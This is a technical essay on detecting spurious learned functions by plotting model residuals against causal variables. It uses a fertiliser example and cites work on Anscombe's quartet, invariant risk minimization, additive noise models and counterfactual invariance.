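# Detecting spurious learned functions by plotting residuals against causal variables

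## What it means to plot residuals against a causal variable

Plotting residuals against causal variables is a way to check a predictive model. A residual is the difference between an observed outcome and the model's prediction of it, and a causal variable is one that would change the outcome if someone changed it. The analyst takes cases that were not used to train the model, plots their residuals on the vertical axis against a causal variable on the horizontal axis, and looks for a pattern. If the residuals rise or fall as the causal variable increases, the model has that variable's effect wrong. One possible reason is that the model relies on another quantity that happened to be correlated with the variable in the training data. The plots come from regression analysis, where statisticians have used them for more than sixty years. Analysts choose which variable to plot using causal inference,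 the study of how to separate causes from mere associations.

The check is needed because accuracy, the usual measure of a model, is an average over all cases. A model with small errors everywhere can have the same average as one with large errors on a few unusual cases. A model that responds to the causes of an outcome can also have the same average as one that responds to something correlated with those causes, as long as the correlation holds.

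### Equal scores, different functions

A common score for numerical outcomes is R², which equals one minus the mean squared residual divided by the variance of the outcome. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always predicting the average, and a negative value means worse than that. In 1973 the statistician Francis Anscombe published four invented datasets, known as Anscombe's quartet, that show how little you can infer from such a score. Each has eleven points. In all four, the mean of x is 9, the mean of y is 7.5, the best-fitting straight line is y = 3 + 0.5x, and R² is about 0.67. In regression output from Duke University, R² is 0.6663 for one dataset and 0.6667 for another, and the residual standard error is 1.236 for both.

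*Residuals*, a set of Lancaster University lecture slides, lists the residuals for all four datasets, and they have almost nothing in common. In one dataset they scatter between −1.9 and 1.8 in no order, as residuals do when a straight line is the right model. In another they rise from −1.9 to 1.3 in the middle of the range and fall back to −1.9, because the points lie on a curve. In a third they fall steadily from 0.4 to −1.2, except for one outlier at 3.2. Cherry drops that point in *Simple Linear Regression*, a University of Waterloo course sheet, and the other ten fall almost exactly on a different line, with a slope of 0.35 and an R² above 0.999. In the last dataset ten points share the value x = 8, so the slope depends entirely on the one point at x = 19. That point has the most influence on the line, yet its residual is zero, which suggests that small residuals don't guarantee a sound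 model.

Anscombe held the fitted function fixed and varied the data. In machine learning, it is more common for many different functions to fit one dataset equally well. Biecek, Baniecki and colleagues (2023) built an example in *Performance is not enough*. They generated data from y = sin((3x₁ + x₂)/5) plus noise, and added a variable x₃ that is not in the equation but correlates at 0.9 with both x₁ and x₂. Then they trained a linear regression, a decision tree, a random forest (an average of many trees) and a neural network. On separate test data, all four have an R² of 0.729 and a root mean squared error of 0.354. Yet the tree uses only x₁, the regression gives x₃ a small negative weight, the forest gives it a positive one, and the network's prediction rises over part of the range of x₃ and falls over another part. Biecek and colleagues controlled the random seeds and settings to make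 the scores agree, so their example shows that this can happen but not how often.

The four models' residuals were also strongly correlated with each other, possibly because noise in y dominates all of them. Comparing raw errors therefore does little to distinguish the models.

Researchers have several names for this situation. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) defines *model multiplicity* as two models coming within a set tolerance of each other on every chosen performance measure while differing by more than a set amount on something else. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) emphasizes that developers who test only on a random sample from the training distribution cannot tell apart predictors that will behave differently on other distributions. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025)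 describes equally accurate medical models that may put the same patient at low, medium or high risk, which could mean monitoring, admission or intensive care. It also finds that such conflicts become rarer when larger models bring higher accuracy.

### The terms, on one example

Suppose a grower raises seedlings on different doses of fertiliser. Let C be the dose and Y the growth, both measured from their averages and in units that give C a variance of 1. Growth depends on the dose and on chance, so Y = C + e, with Var(e) = 0.04. The pots are numbered roughly in order of dose, so the pot number, suitably rescaled, is S = C + u, with Var(u) = 0.04. The errors e and u are independent of C and of each other. Someone then trains a model to predict growth from the pot numbers alone.

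The *learned function*, f(X), is the trained model's mapping from inputs X to predictions. Here the only input is S. The covariance of S and Y is 1 and the variance of S is 1.04, so least squares gives f(X) = S/1.04 ≈ 0.96 S. The *residual* is R = Y − f(X), which is unrelated to the "residual stream" inside a transformer. The model has a high R² of 0.92 even though it has learned nothing about fertiliser.

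Dose is a *causal variable* because raising it would change the plants' growth, whereas pot number is not, since repainting the pots would have no effect on the plants. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) also bases this distinction on the effect of an intervention, and notes that most sciences call a correlation spurious if intervening on one variable would not change the other. Its example is the correlation between the tide and the brightness of the night, both of which depend on the phase of the moon. Altering the tide would not light the sky, but the relation is stable, and a forecaster could use it for a lifetime.

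For prediction, we can therefore define a *spurious feature* more narrowly, as one whose correlation with the outcome in the training data can change while the causes of the outcome keep working as before. Pot numbers are spurious because the next employee may number the pots from the other end of the bench. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) explains that such correlations often come from confounders (common causes) and unobserved variables, which is why ordinary changes in the data disrupt them.

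A *distribution shift* is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is later used on. Two kinds matter here. In a *shift in the causal variable*, only how often each value of C occurs changes, as when the grower uses heavy doses more often next season but numbers the pots as before. In a *shift in the spurious relation*, the link between S and C, or between S and Y, changes, as it does with the new employee. The pot-number model will lose little accuracy in the season of heavy doses.

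The *residual curve* is the average residual at each value of the causal variable, m(c) = E[R | C = c]. We call the curve flat only if it is zero everywhere, so a level line above or below zero is not flat. For the grower's model, R = C + e − 0.96(C + u) = 0.04C + e − 0.96u. Because the errors e and u average to zero at every dose, m(c) = 0.04c.

### Making the plot

1. List the variables that cause the outcome, using knowledge of the subject, and obtain their values for every case, whether or not the model receives them as inputs.
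2. Take *held-out data*, which come from the training distribution but had no part in fitting the model, and compute R = Y − f(X) for each case.
3. Plot R against each causal variable in turn, one point per case.
4. Fit a smooth curve through the points, for example a running average. The result estimates m(c).
5. Look for slope, curvature, steps, and changes in how widely the points spread around the curve, with a formal test where the eye is unsure.

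Interpreting a residual plot requires knowing which variables are causes, and this can't be determined from the data alone. *Causal inference is not just a statistics problem* (D'Agostino McGowan, Gerke and Barrett, 2023) presents four datasets with different causal structures but similar scatter plots. In each, x predicts y with a slope of 1, and a third variable z correlates with x at 0.7. The equations behind the datasets show how a residual plot can mislead. In one dataset, z is a confounder, a cause of both x and y, and the true effect of x is 0.5. The model f = x is therefore wrong, and its residuals have a slope of 0.5 against z. In another, z is a collider, a consequence of both x and y, and f = x is exactly right. Its residuals still have a slope of 0.25 against z, because z depends partly on the random noise in y. An analyst who mistook this z for a cause would reject a correct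 model.

D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues recommend talking to subject experts and drawing a diagram of the presumed causes before computing anything. If nobody knows the mechanism, the order of events helps a little, because a variable determined after the outcome cannot have caused it.

Held-out data matter because a large neural network can fit its training data perfectly, which makes every training residual zero whatever function the network computes. Fitting also distorts the residuals of simple models. Least squares, for example, forces the training residuals to have zero slope against every input in the regression. If data are scarce, the analyst can split them into parts, train on all but one part, compute residuals on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been left out once.

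Software makes these plots easy to produce. In *Model residuals audit*, Gosiewska and Mikołajczyk demonstrate auditor, an R package that plots any model's residuals against its predictions, the observed outcomes or any chosen variable. They compare a random forest with a linear regression on an invented dataset of dragon lifespans. They find that the forest's residuals grow with the number of scars a dragon has, and conclude that the regression fits better. However, their code computes the residuals on the training data, which makes the forest look more accurate than it is. The gap between the two models would probably be wider on new data.

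### Reading the plot

If C raises the outcome, an upward slope in the residuals means that the predictions rise too little as C increases, and a downward slope means that they rise too much. Curvature suggests that the model has fitted the wrong shape, such as a straight line where the real effect levels off. The arch in Anscombe's quartet is the textbook case. A step suggests that the model lacks a threshold or category, such as a change of instrument or a rule that starts to apply at a certain age. If the curve is flat but the points fan out, the outcome may be noisier at some values of C, or the effect of C may depend on another variable, so that errors in opposite directions cancel in the average.

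None of these patterns is enough to identify its cause. Suppose the grower throws away the pot numbers and measures the dose with a poor gauge, whose error also has variance 0.04. The arithmetic is the same, so the new model has an R² of 0.92 and a residual slope of 0.04 against the true dose, even though it contains no spurious feature. A flat curve also doesn't prove that a model uses C.

The variable on the horizontal axis determines what the analyst can find. The slides from Lancaster University list three choices: the fitted values, explanatory variables in the model, and explanatory variables outside it, such as the order in time. A plot against the prediction is convenient when there are hundreds of inputs, because it needs only one graph, and it is good for finding predictions that are too extreme or not extreme enough. A plot against an input that the model used can reveal a wrong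 shape for that input. Both plots are flat for the grower's model, because least squares has already removed any slope against S and the prediction is just S multiplied by 0.96. Of the three plots, only the one against dose, which the model never received, has a slope.

That slope is easy to miss. At a dose two standard deviations above average, the mean residual is 0.08, while individual residuals scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of 0.28. Dose accounts for about 2% of the variance of the residuals.

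Statisticians had plots of this sort long before machine learning researchers needed them. Anscombe and John Tukey (1963) collected recent graphical and numerical techniques in *The Examination and Analysis of Residuals* so that more people would try them. They worked mainly with the residuals left after subtracting row and column averages from two-way tables of measurements. Ten years later, in the article that introduced the quartet, Anscombe was still complaining that students learned to regard looking at the data as cheating. Cook and Weisberg (1982) wrote a book on the subject, *Residuals and Influence in Regression*.

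The first of two refinements from that tradition, the *added-variable plot*, removes from C whatever the model's inputs already predict. The analyst regresses growth and dose separately on pot number, then plots the growth residuals against the dose residuals. The slope equals the coefficient that dose would have if the analyst added it to the growth regression. Here that coefficient is 1, and the dose residuals account for about half the variance of the growth residuals, whereas dose itself accounted for 2%, so a tilt that was barely visible in the same held-out pots becomes an obvious line. An analyst who does not know what a complicated model relies on can regress C on the model's prediction instead, which gives the same plot in this example. The poor gauge would also produce this line, so the refinement makes the problem easier to see but does not help identify its cause.

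A *partial residual plot* adds a variable's fitted contribution back to the residuals and plots the sum against that variable. It is meant to show the shape of a relation already in the model. For pot number, the sum is R + 0.96 S, which equals Y, and the plot is a straight line with a slope of 0.96. The grower could not tell from this plot that pot numbers have no effect on plants.

### When the relation changes

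Now the new employee numbers the pots from the other end, so that S = −C + u. The effect of fertiliser and the model are unchanged, but the residual becomes R = C + e − 0.96(−C + u) = 1.96 C + e − 0.96 u. The mean squared residual is 3.92 and the outcome variance is 1.04, so R² is −2.8.

A grower who suspected a problem could have found it without waiting for the new employee, by assigning the numbers at random. This would produce *decorrelated test data*, which someone has collected or built so that the causal variable and the spurious feature are no longer correlated. If S is independent of C and its variance is unchanged, then R = C + e − 0.96 S, and the slope of the residuals against dose is 1, so the residuals contain the whole effect of fertiliser.

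| Data | Pot numbers | Slope of residuals against dose | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out, numbered as in training | S = C + u | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Decorrelated | S independent of C | 1 | −0.92 |
| Reversed | S = −C + u | 1.96 | −2.8 |

A model that used the dose itself, f = C, would have an R² of 0.96 and a flat residual curve in every row.

In this example the causal model also scores slightly better on the training distribution, but a causal model can score worse there. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation in which shape determines a label and colour merely agrees with it most of the time. As the agreement in training rises to 98%, a classifier trained in the ordinary way comes to depend on colour, and its training accuracy climbs toward 99%. Its accuracy is about 14% when the relation between colour and label reverses. A classifier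 that uses only shape stays near 85% throughout. Someone comparing the two only on the training distribution would therefore choose the classifier that depends on colour.

The more closely the spurious feature follows the cause in training, the fainter the warning in the residual plot and the worse the failure when the relation reverses. If v is the variance of u, the residual slope is v/(1 + v) on data numbered as in training and (2 + v)/(1 + v) after the reversal. With sloppy numbering, v = 0.25, the slopes are 0.20 and 1.80. With careful numbering, v = 0.01, they are 0.01 and 1.99. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* observes that a model can learn to tell spurious features from dependable ones only if its training set contains cases where the spurious correlation breaks. The person reading the plot also needs such cases, since the grower's slope of 0.04 comes entirely from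 pots whose number and dose disagree.

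## What theory says the plot can and cannot reveal

The grower's pot-number model never received the dose, but many models receive the causal variable C along with every other column in the dataset. If such a model's residual curve against C is not flat, another function of the same inputs predicts better, and the model has misused C. A flat curve does not rule out misuse, because a well-trained model will have one whichever features it relies on.

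### What a slope proves

The proof consists of building the better predictor. Add the residual curve to the model, which gives g(X) = f(X) + m(C). This needs no new information, because C is already an input. The new error is R − m(C). Since m(C) is the average of R at each value of C, E[R m(C)] = E[m(C)²], and therefore

E[(R − m(C))²] = E[R²] − 2E[R m(C)] + E[m(C)²] = E[R²] − E[m(C)²].

Adding the curve m(C) to the model reduces the mean squared error by E[m(C)²], which is more than zero unless the curve is flat. If the grower's model were f = 0.8C, for example, the residuals would have a slope of 0.2 against dose, and adding 0.2C would cut the mean squared error from 0.08 to 0.04.

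*DADF* (2026), a method for predicting how long users of a recommender system will watch an item, uses the same step with all available information in place of C. In theory, adding the average residual given that information produces the best possible predictor, but that average has to be estimated from limited data, so *DADF* requires checking the gain on held-out data.

A model can misuse C without using a spurious feature. Many training methods shrink a model's coefficients to prevent overfitting, and these could easily produce a model like f = 0.8C.

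### What a flat curve fails to prove

Now suppose that training has gone as well as it can, so that f(X) = E[Y | X], the average outcome among cases with the same inputs. No function of X has a lower mean squared error. Among cases with the same inputs the residuals average zero, so E[R | X] = 0. If C is one of the inputs, or a function of them, then

m(c) = E[R | C = c] = E[ E[R | X] | C = c ] = 0.

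The middle step averages the residuals over cases with identical inputs, and then over all the inputs that share the value c. This works the same way whichever inputs f relies on. The argument also applies to any other function of the inputs, so a plot against the prediction or the spurious feature itself will be flat too, as long as the data come from the training distribution.

Suppose the grower's assistant shelves the plants by size, with some mistakes, so that shelf position is S = Y + u. Growth is still Y = C + e, with the same variances as before, and C, e and u all follow normal distributions. The model receives both the dose and the shelf position. Given the dose, growth is uncertain by a variance of 0.04, and the shelf position measures growth with an error of the same variance, so the two deserve equal weight. The best predictor is f = (C + S)/2, and its residual is

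R = C + e − (C + C + e + u)/2 = (e − u)/2.

The residual no longer contains the dose, so the curve is flat. The residual's variance is 0.02 and R² is 0.98. A model that used the dose alone would have an R² of 0.96, so anyone choosing by accuracy would choose the model that uses the shelves.

The next assistant starts from the other end of the shelves, so S = −Y + u. The residual becomes R = C + 1.5e − 0.5u. Its slope against dose is 1, and R² is about −0.06. The dose-only model still has an R² of 0.96.

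The plot would show no more sign of a problem if the predictor relied more heavily on the shelves. If the original assistant makes very few mistakes, with a variance of 0.0004, the best predictor gives shelf position a weight of 0.99 and dose a weight of 0.01. On data from that season, R² is above 0.999 and the plot against dose is still flat, but after the reversal R² is about −2.9.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses an example of the same form, with a cause, an outcome and an effect of the outcome. The cause and the noise in the outcome both have a variance of 10 in the first training environment and 20 in the second, while the noise in the effect has a variance of 1. The best predictor gives the effect a weight of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. Only the model that uses the cause alone has the same coefficients in both, and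 only that model has a bounded error over every environment the paper considers.

Plotting residuals against the cause would not reveal any of this. The two weights always add up to 1, so the residuals have no slope against the cause in either environment, even when a single model is fitted to both. Plots of that model's residuals against the effect, one for each environment, would have slopes of about −0.015 and 0.008. The opposite signs are only very weak evidence of a problem.

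Arjovsky and colleagues propose training on several environments and looking for a representation of the inputs for which the same final predictor is optimal in every environment. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out that this works only if the spurious correlation varies across the training environments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) also describes a simple setting in which the method favours an invariant predictor that generalises worse. Still, the approach uses information that a single training distribution doesn't contain.

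If fertiliser acts only through the nitrogen in the soil, and the inputs include an exact nitrogen measurement, the best predictor has a flat curve even though it doesn't use the dose. *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning* (Vowels, 2022) demonstrates a similar effect with random forests and neural networks, which can make variables look unimportant even when they matter to the causal system and correlate strongly with the outcome.

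### Why an honest model can fail

The proof that the curve is flat requires C to be a function of the inputs. An analyst can still check models that never received C, as with the pot numbers, but a slope is then ambiguous.

The grower's poor gauge gave the same slope as the pot numbers, and no analysis of the same data could have told them apart. The gauge reading G and the pot number S both equal the dose plus an error of the same variance. If the error distributions also have the same shape, then dose, reading and growth have the same joint distribution as dose, pot number and growth. Anything an analyst computes from the held-out data, such as a residual curve, confidence band or test result, depends only on those three columns, so it has the same distribution in both cases, however large the sample. The slope of 0.04 shows how imperfectly the input tracks the dose, but not why.

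An intervention distinguishes the two. If the grower reassigns the doses at random after numbering the pots, the gauge readings change with the doses, so the slope for the gauge stays at 0.04. The pot numbers stay the same and no longer relate to the doses, so their slope rises to 1, as it would with randomly assigned numbers. The new employee's unplanned reversal has a similar effect.

Real datasets often contain both a noisy measurement of the cause and a spurious correlate. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) analyze this case for linear models with normal noise in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. In their setup, one feature affects the outcome and a second does not, but the two share a common cause. If the model receives the true value of the first feature, least squares gives the second zero weight. With any measurement error in the first feature, the second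 gets some weight. As that error grows without limit, the weight on the first feature goes to zero and the weight on the second approaches a fixed value. Kaushik and colleagues argue that neural networks are in a similar position even when nothing is wrong with the data, because the features they learn from a finite sample are imperfect versions of the real ones.

They tested the idea on film reviews, using words that human editors had marked as necessary to the sentiment. A linear classifier trained on the original reviews correctly classified 87.8% of test reviews from the same site and 79.9% of reviews from Yelp. Replacing the marked words with noise lowered accuracy by about 11% on the film reviews and 28.7% on Yelp. Replacing the unmarked words lowered it by about 10% on the film reviews but raised it by 1.5% on Yelp. These results fit the theory, although a review has no true causal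 variable to compare with.

An awkward consequence of Kaushik and colleagues' result is that adding a spurious feature can make a residual plot look better. Suppose the grower's model receives both the gauge reading (G) and the pot number (S), with independent errors of variance 0.04. The best predictor is then about 0.49(G + S), and its residual slope is 0.02, half that of the model that uses the gauge alone. The table compares five models on the training distribution and after the relation between the spurious feature and the plants reverses.

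| Inputs | Slope against dose, as in training | R², as in training | Slope after reversal | R² after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | 0 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Dose and shelf position | 0 | 0.98 | 1 | −0.06 |
| Gauge | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Gauge and pot number | 0.02 | 0.94 | 1 | −0.02 |
| Pot number | 0.04 | 0.92 | 1.96 | −2.8 |

The gauge model has one of the steepest slopes in training and is one of only two models that survive the reversal.

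### The slope against the outcome itself

Some analysts put the observed outcome on the horizontal axis. That plot nearly always has a slope, and for a calibrated model its size depends only on R². A predictor is *calibrated* if, among cases with the same prediction, the average outcome equals that prediction. Its residuals are then uncorrelated with its predictions. Since Y = f(X) + R, it follows that Cov(R, Y) = Var(R), and the slope of the residuals against the outcome is

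Var(R) / Var(Y) = 1 − R².

The slope is 0.04 for the grower's dose-only model, which is exactly right, and 0.02 for the model that uses the shelves. Comparing calibrated models by this slope is the same as comparing them by accuracy and has all the same weaknesses.

The pattern has caused problems in brain-age research, where a model predicts people's ages from brain scans and researchers interpret a prediction above the true age as a sign of accelerated ageing. *A Nonlinear Simulation Framework Supports Adjusting for Age When Analyzing BrainAGE* (Le, Kuplicki and colleagues, 2018) explains that any such model that predicts imperfectly will overestimate the ages of young people and underestimate those of old people. Any trait that varies with age can then appear related to brain ageing. The paper recommends including true age as a variable in every later analysis of the gap between predicted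 and true age.

Lee and Chen (2024), in *A Systematic Bias of Machine Learning Regression Models and Its Correction*, treat the slope as a defect and remove it. They demonstrate the slope on a simulated dataset with 200 independent predictors, each with a coefficient of 0.1. The predictors and the noise all have a variance of 1. The four standard methods they test, including random forests and the lasso (a regression that shrinks coefficients), all underpredict high outcomes and overpredict low ones. The true function would do the same, because it has a variance of 2 and the outcome has a variance of 3. Its R² is therefore 2/3, and its residuals have a slope of 1/3 against the outcome.

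Lee and Chen's correction forces the average prediction to match the average outcome separately for cases above and below the mean. In a smaller linear simulation, it reduces the slope for kernel ridge regression, a flexible curve-fitting method, from 0.39 to 0.12 on test data. It also raises the root mean squared error from 0.54 to 0.64, which Lee and Chen accept in order to remove the bias.

The disagreement is partly about the word "calibrated". *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference* (2026) requires a well-calibrated predictor to have errors uncorrelated with the observed outcome. *DADF* keeps the older definition, based on the average outcome at a given prediction, and warns that a curve against the observed outcome can contain variation that no model could remove. *DADF*'s definition is better for detecting a wrong learned function, because the other definition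 would reject the grower's correct model.

A smaller slope can still be desirable. Property assessors in the United States often overvalue cheap homes relative to expensive ones, which shifts the tax burden onto the owners of cheap homes whatever the statistical cause. In *Fair Property Tax*, Acevedo Villena, Lu and colleagues (2026) worked with the assessor's office of Cook County, Illinois, on training methods that reduce this pattern. One method gives more weight to errors on the cheapest and most expensive homes. On held-out sales, it moved a standard index of the pattern from −0.088 to −0.045 but raised the root mean squared error of the logarithm of price by 3.1%. An assessor might well accept that loss of accuracy for a fairer tax, but the smaller slope doesn't show that the new model is any closer to what causes a house to be valuable.

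### Full independence of the residuals

A flat curve shows only that the average residual stays constant. Statistical independence from the inputs is a stronger condition, because it requires the residual's whole distribution, including its spread, to be the same for all input values.

The shelf example passes even this test when all the variables are jointly normal. The residual (e − u)/2 is uncorrelated with both dose and shelf position, and under joint normality this implies that it is independent of them.

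With other distributions, the test can succeed where the plot fails. Suppose half of the seeds come from a vigorous strain, so that e is either 0.2 or −0.2 with equal probability. Its variance is still 0.04. The best predictor is now C + 0.2 tanh(5(S − C)), which estimates the strain from the gap between shelf position and dose. When the gap is zero, the two strains are equally likely, and the residual has a standard deviation of 0.2. When the gap is 0.4, the strain is nearly certain, and the standard deviation is about 0.05. A plot of the residuals against dose shows no pattern in the average or spread, but a plot against S − C is wide in the middle and narrow at the ends.

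In *Nonlinear causal discovery with additive noise models* (2008), Hoyer, Janzing and colleagues used the independence of residuals to infer which of two correlated variables is the cause. In an *additive noise model*, the effect equals some function of the cause plus noise that is independent of the cause. Their method fits a flexible curve predicting y from x, tests whether the residuals are independent of x, then repeats the process with x and y exchanged. If only one direction passes the test, it is tentatively taken as the causal direction. If both pass, the method cannot identify the cause, and if neither passes, the true mechanism is more complicated than the model allows.

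Usually, the residuals can be independent of the predictor in at most one direction. If y = x + x³ + noise, changing x shifts the distribution of y without changing its shape. But the shape of the distribution of x changes with y, so no curve predicting x from y leaves residuals independent of y. Hoyer and colleagues prove that, under mild smoothness conditions, exceptions are rare. For a given curve and noise distribution, the distributions of the cause that allow a reverse model lie in a three-dimensional space, while the space of all possible distributions has infinitely many dimensions. The most important exception is a straight-line relation with a normally distributed cause and noise, where the residuals can always be independent in both directions.

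The method was tried on three real datasets whose causal direction is not in doubt. A low p-value here is strong evidence that the residuals depend on the supposed cause.

| Data | p-value, correct direction | p-value, reverse direction |
|---|---|---|
| Old Faithful geyser: length of an eruption causes the wait for the next | 0.5 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Abalone: age causes shell length | 0.19 | below 10⁻¹⁵ |
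| 349 German weather stations: altitude causes temperature | 0.017 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

In each case the correct direction fits far better. But at the 2% threshold that Hoyer and colleagues used in their simulations, even the correct altitude model would fail. A real relation rarely satisfies the assumptions exactly, so a large enough sample could lead an analyst to reject a model that is right for most purposes.

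### What independence implies about interventions

Schultheiss and Bühlmann (2024), in *Assessing the Overall and Partial Causal Well-Specification of Nonlinear Additive Noise Models*, apply the idea to models with many inputs. They ask whether E[Y | X] describes what would happen if someone changed the inputs. Because of the same blind spot, they see little use in asking whether E[Y | X] is correct as an average, since it is correct by definition whatever produced the data.

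Schultheiss and Bühlmann call a model *causally well-specified* if the outcome is the sum of one part that depends on the inputs and another that depends on hidden causes, and those hidden causes are independent of the inputs. Setting the inputs to x by intervention then gives the same distribution of outcomes as observing x. The model also gives the right answer for individual cases. If a case had inputs x and outcome y, changing its inputs to x′ would have produced y + E[Y | x′] − E[Y | x].

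Hidden causes can't be observed, so the test checks a consequence of the model being causally well-specified. The null hypothesis for the whole model is that the residual R = Y − E[Y | X] is independent of all the inputs together. If the test rejects this hypothesis, the model is not causally well-specified. Otherwise, the causal interpretation is plausible but unproven. In the shelf example with normal variables, the residuals are independent of the inputs, yet moving a plant to another shelf would change the prediction but not the plant's size.

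A model that fails as a whole may still capture the effects of some inputs correctly. The null hypothesis for a single input X_j is that R is independent of X_j given the other inputs. It holds if X_j is independent of the hidden causes given the other inputs, and if the effect of X_j on the outcome doesn't depend on the hidden causes. The second condition is met by an outcome of sin(X_j) + sin(H), where H is hidden, but not by sin(X_j + H). When both conditions hold, the model correctly predicts the effect of changing X_j alone, within the range of the data.

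Suppose the temperature of a greenhouse is a hidden confounder. Nobody records it, but it affects both growth and how much water the grower gives. The grower then sets the fertiliser dose according to the amount of water. The model gets the effect of water wrong because water is partly a proxy for temperature. But among plants given the same amount of water, the dose contains no further information about temperature, so the model can still be right about fertiliser. Outside the normal case, the residuals will typically depend on water but not on dose when water is held fixed.

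The tests for single inputs are less helpful if one input is an effect of the outcome. In the example with two strains of seed, the spread of the residuals depends on the gap between shelf position and dose, so both inputs fail their tests. The analyst learns that something is wrong but not that shelf position is the problem. Schultheiss and Bühlmann note that including an effect of the outcome generally spoils the result for all of its measured causes.

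A good model can also fail the independence condition because the outcome is noisier at some input values. Shell length in abalone, for example, varies more at some ages than at others. Schultheiss and Bühlmann therefore extend their method by dividing each residual by its estimated standard deviation at those inputs before testing. The extension needs more data because the scaling removes most of the visible dependence.

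Schultheiss and Bühlmann checked the method against real interventions, using a dataset of gene activity in a line of human cells, with 162,751 measurements of 622 genes. Of these measurements, 10,691 came from undisturbed cells. The rest came from knockdowns, in which experimenters reduced the activity of a particular gene. Schultheiss and Bühlmann ran their tests only on the undisturbed cells, among 28 genes that were always active, and used the knockdowns to check the results.

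In the case they describe most fully, three genes predict a fourth. The test rejects the model as a whole, with a p-value of about 10⁻²⁷. They then split the data at random 25 times, fitted a model on each half, and used the other half to select the genes on which the residuals seemed to depend. They selected X15 in 41 of the 50 runs, X10 in 22 and X12 in 19. The method therefore accepts the effects of X10 and X12 and rejects that of X15. The knockdown results are consistent with this. Reducing any of the three changes the target gene, so all three are causes. Reducing the target has no clear effect on X10 or X12, but it changes X15 (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁵). X15 and the target apparently influence each other, which a one-way model cannot represent.

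Schultheiss and Bühlmann report six target genes, and the method's selection matches the knockdowns exactly for four of them. For one target it accepted no predictors, and for another it accepted two that it should have rejected. In both failures, the predictor that the knockdowns cleared was among those that came up most often in the residual analysis, so the ranking was badly wrong, not just imprecise. The six targets are also a favourable sample, because they included only targets with at least one predictor that the knockdowns cleared. They say that for many other genes every predictor seemed to be in a feedback loop.

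The knockdowns also give some idea of whether predictions are more robust for genes that pass the test. For the target described above, the model's average prediction was off by about 5% and 8% when experimenters knocked down the accepted genes, and by 12% when they knocked down X15. In the other three successful cases, the error for the accepted gene was also no larger than for the rejected ones, although some of the differences were tiny. Schultheiss and Bühlmann advise caution because most knockdowns pushed the genes outside the range of the training data, where any fitted curve may be poor.

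### When the outcome causes the inputs

In many prediction problems, the outcome causes the inputs. For example, a disease changes how an X-ray looks, but editing the image would not affect the disease. A residual plot for such a problem needs a different interpretation than one for a problem where the inputs cause the outcome, even if the model uses only genuine signs of disease.

Suppose the severity of a disease is Y = C + e, where C is a risk factor such as age, and the image contains a single sign of the disease, X = Y + w, where w also has a variance of 0.04. The best predictor from the image is about 0.96X, and its residuals have a slope of about 0.04 against the risk factor. This slope appears without any error in the radiologist's model, because the image is an imperfect record of the disease and the risk factor contains some of the missing information.

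Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, work out which statistical conditions a good model should meet in each causal direction. They start from a variable Z that should not influence predictions, such as the hospital that took the X-ray. A model is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if its prediction for each case would have been the same had Z been different and everything else equal. Nobody can observe the same X-ray from two hospitals at once, so they derive conditions that ordinary data can test:

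- If the outcome causes the inputs, predictions must be independent of Z among cases with the same outcome.
- If the inputs cause the outcome, and Z and the outcome are correlated because of a common cause, predictions must be independent of Z over all cases.
- If the inputs cause the outcome, and the correlation comes from how someone selected the cases, predictions must again be independent of Z among cases with the same outcome. This version also requires that the features affected by Z add nothing useful for prediction.

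Suppose one hospital treats sicker patients. An accurate model will predict more disease there, so requiring its predictions to be independent of hospital over all cases would penalise an accurate model. Among equally sick patients, however, the predictions should not depend on the hospital. An analyst can check this by plotting residuals against hospital separately for each level of disease, because at a fixed outcome the residual is just a constant minus the prediction. The average residual changes with the outcome, so the averages in these plots will not be zero, and the analyst should compare them between hospitals.

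Veitch and colleagues tested what happens when someone uses the wrong condition. They took Amazon reviews of clothing, made the words "the" and "a" carry irrelevant information that correlated with the review score, and trained language models to predict the score from the text. The score is a cause of the text, so the right condition is the one that applies among cases with the same outcome. Training with a penalty for violating that condition reduced the share of predictions that flipped when the researchers altered the irrelevant words to 1.4%. With a penalty for violating the wrong condition, the best result was 2.8%, and strong versions of the penalty badly reduced accuracy.

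In another experiment, models predicted whether a product was clothing, and the researchers swapped positive and negative adjectives in its reviews. Training with the mismatched penalty made the models more sensitive to the swaps than training with no penalty. The results were similar on a dataset of sentence pairs in which the word "not" is a misleading clue of contradiction. The matched penalty greatly improved accuracy on the group of examples where accuracy was lowest, while the mismatched penalty did no better than ordinary training.

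A model can meet the right condition without being invariant. The condition applies to whole distributions of predictions, so a model can satisfy it while its predictions for individual cases change with Z in ways that cancel out. The theory also assumes that the part of the input unaffected by Z is independent of Z, apart from any link through the outcome. The grower's data violate that assumption because dose and pot number are correlated. The correct model uses only the dose, so its predictions are correlated with pot number, and requiring predictions to be independent of pot number would rule it out.

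## Residual patterns and error under distribution shift

If only the distribution of the causal variable changes, a model with a flat residual curve still has an average error of zero. Under stronger assumptions, the height of the curve determines how much the squared error can grow. Neither result applies when the spurious relation changes. On real data, models that use only causal features have usually done worse in new places than models that use all features.

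### Reweighting the residual curve

Suppose the grower uses heavy doses more often next season. Let w(c) be the density ratio, meaning how common dose c is in the new data relative to the old. If the plants and pot numbers at each dose have the same distribution as before, the average residual at that dose is still m(c), and only its weight in the overall average changes. The new average residual is therefore

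E_new[R] = E[w(C) m(C)],

where the expectation on the right is over the old data. If the curve is flat, this is zero for every w, provided that every dose in the new data also occurred in the old.

The curve for the pot-number model has a slope of about 0.04 (0.0385 before rounding). If the mean dose moves from 0 to 5, the mean error becomes 0.0385 × 5 ≈ 0.19. Growth then averages 5, so the model underpredicts it by about 4% on average.

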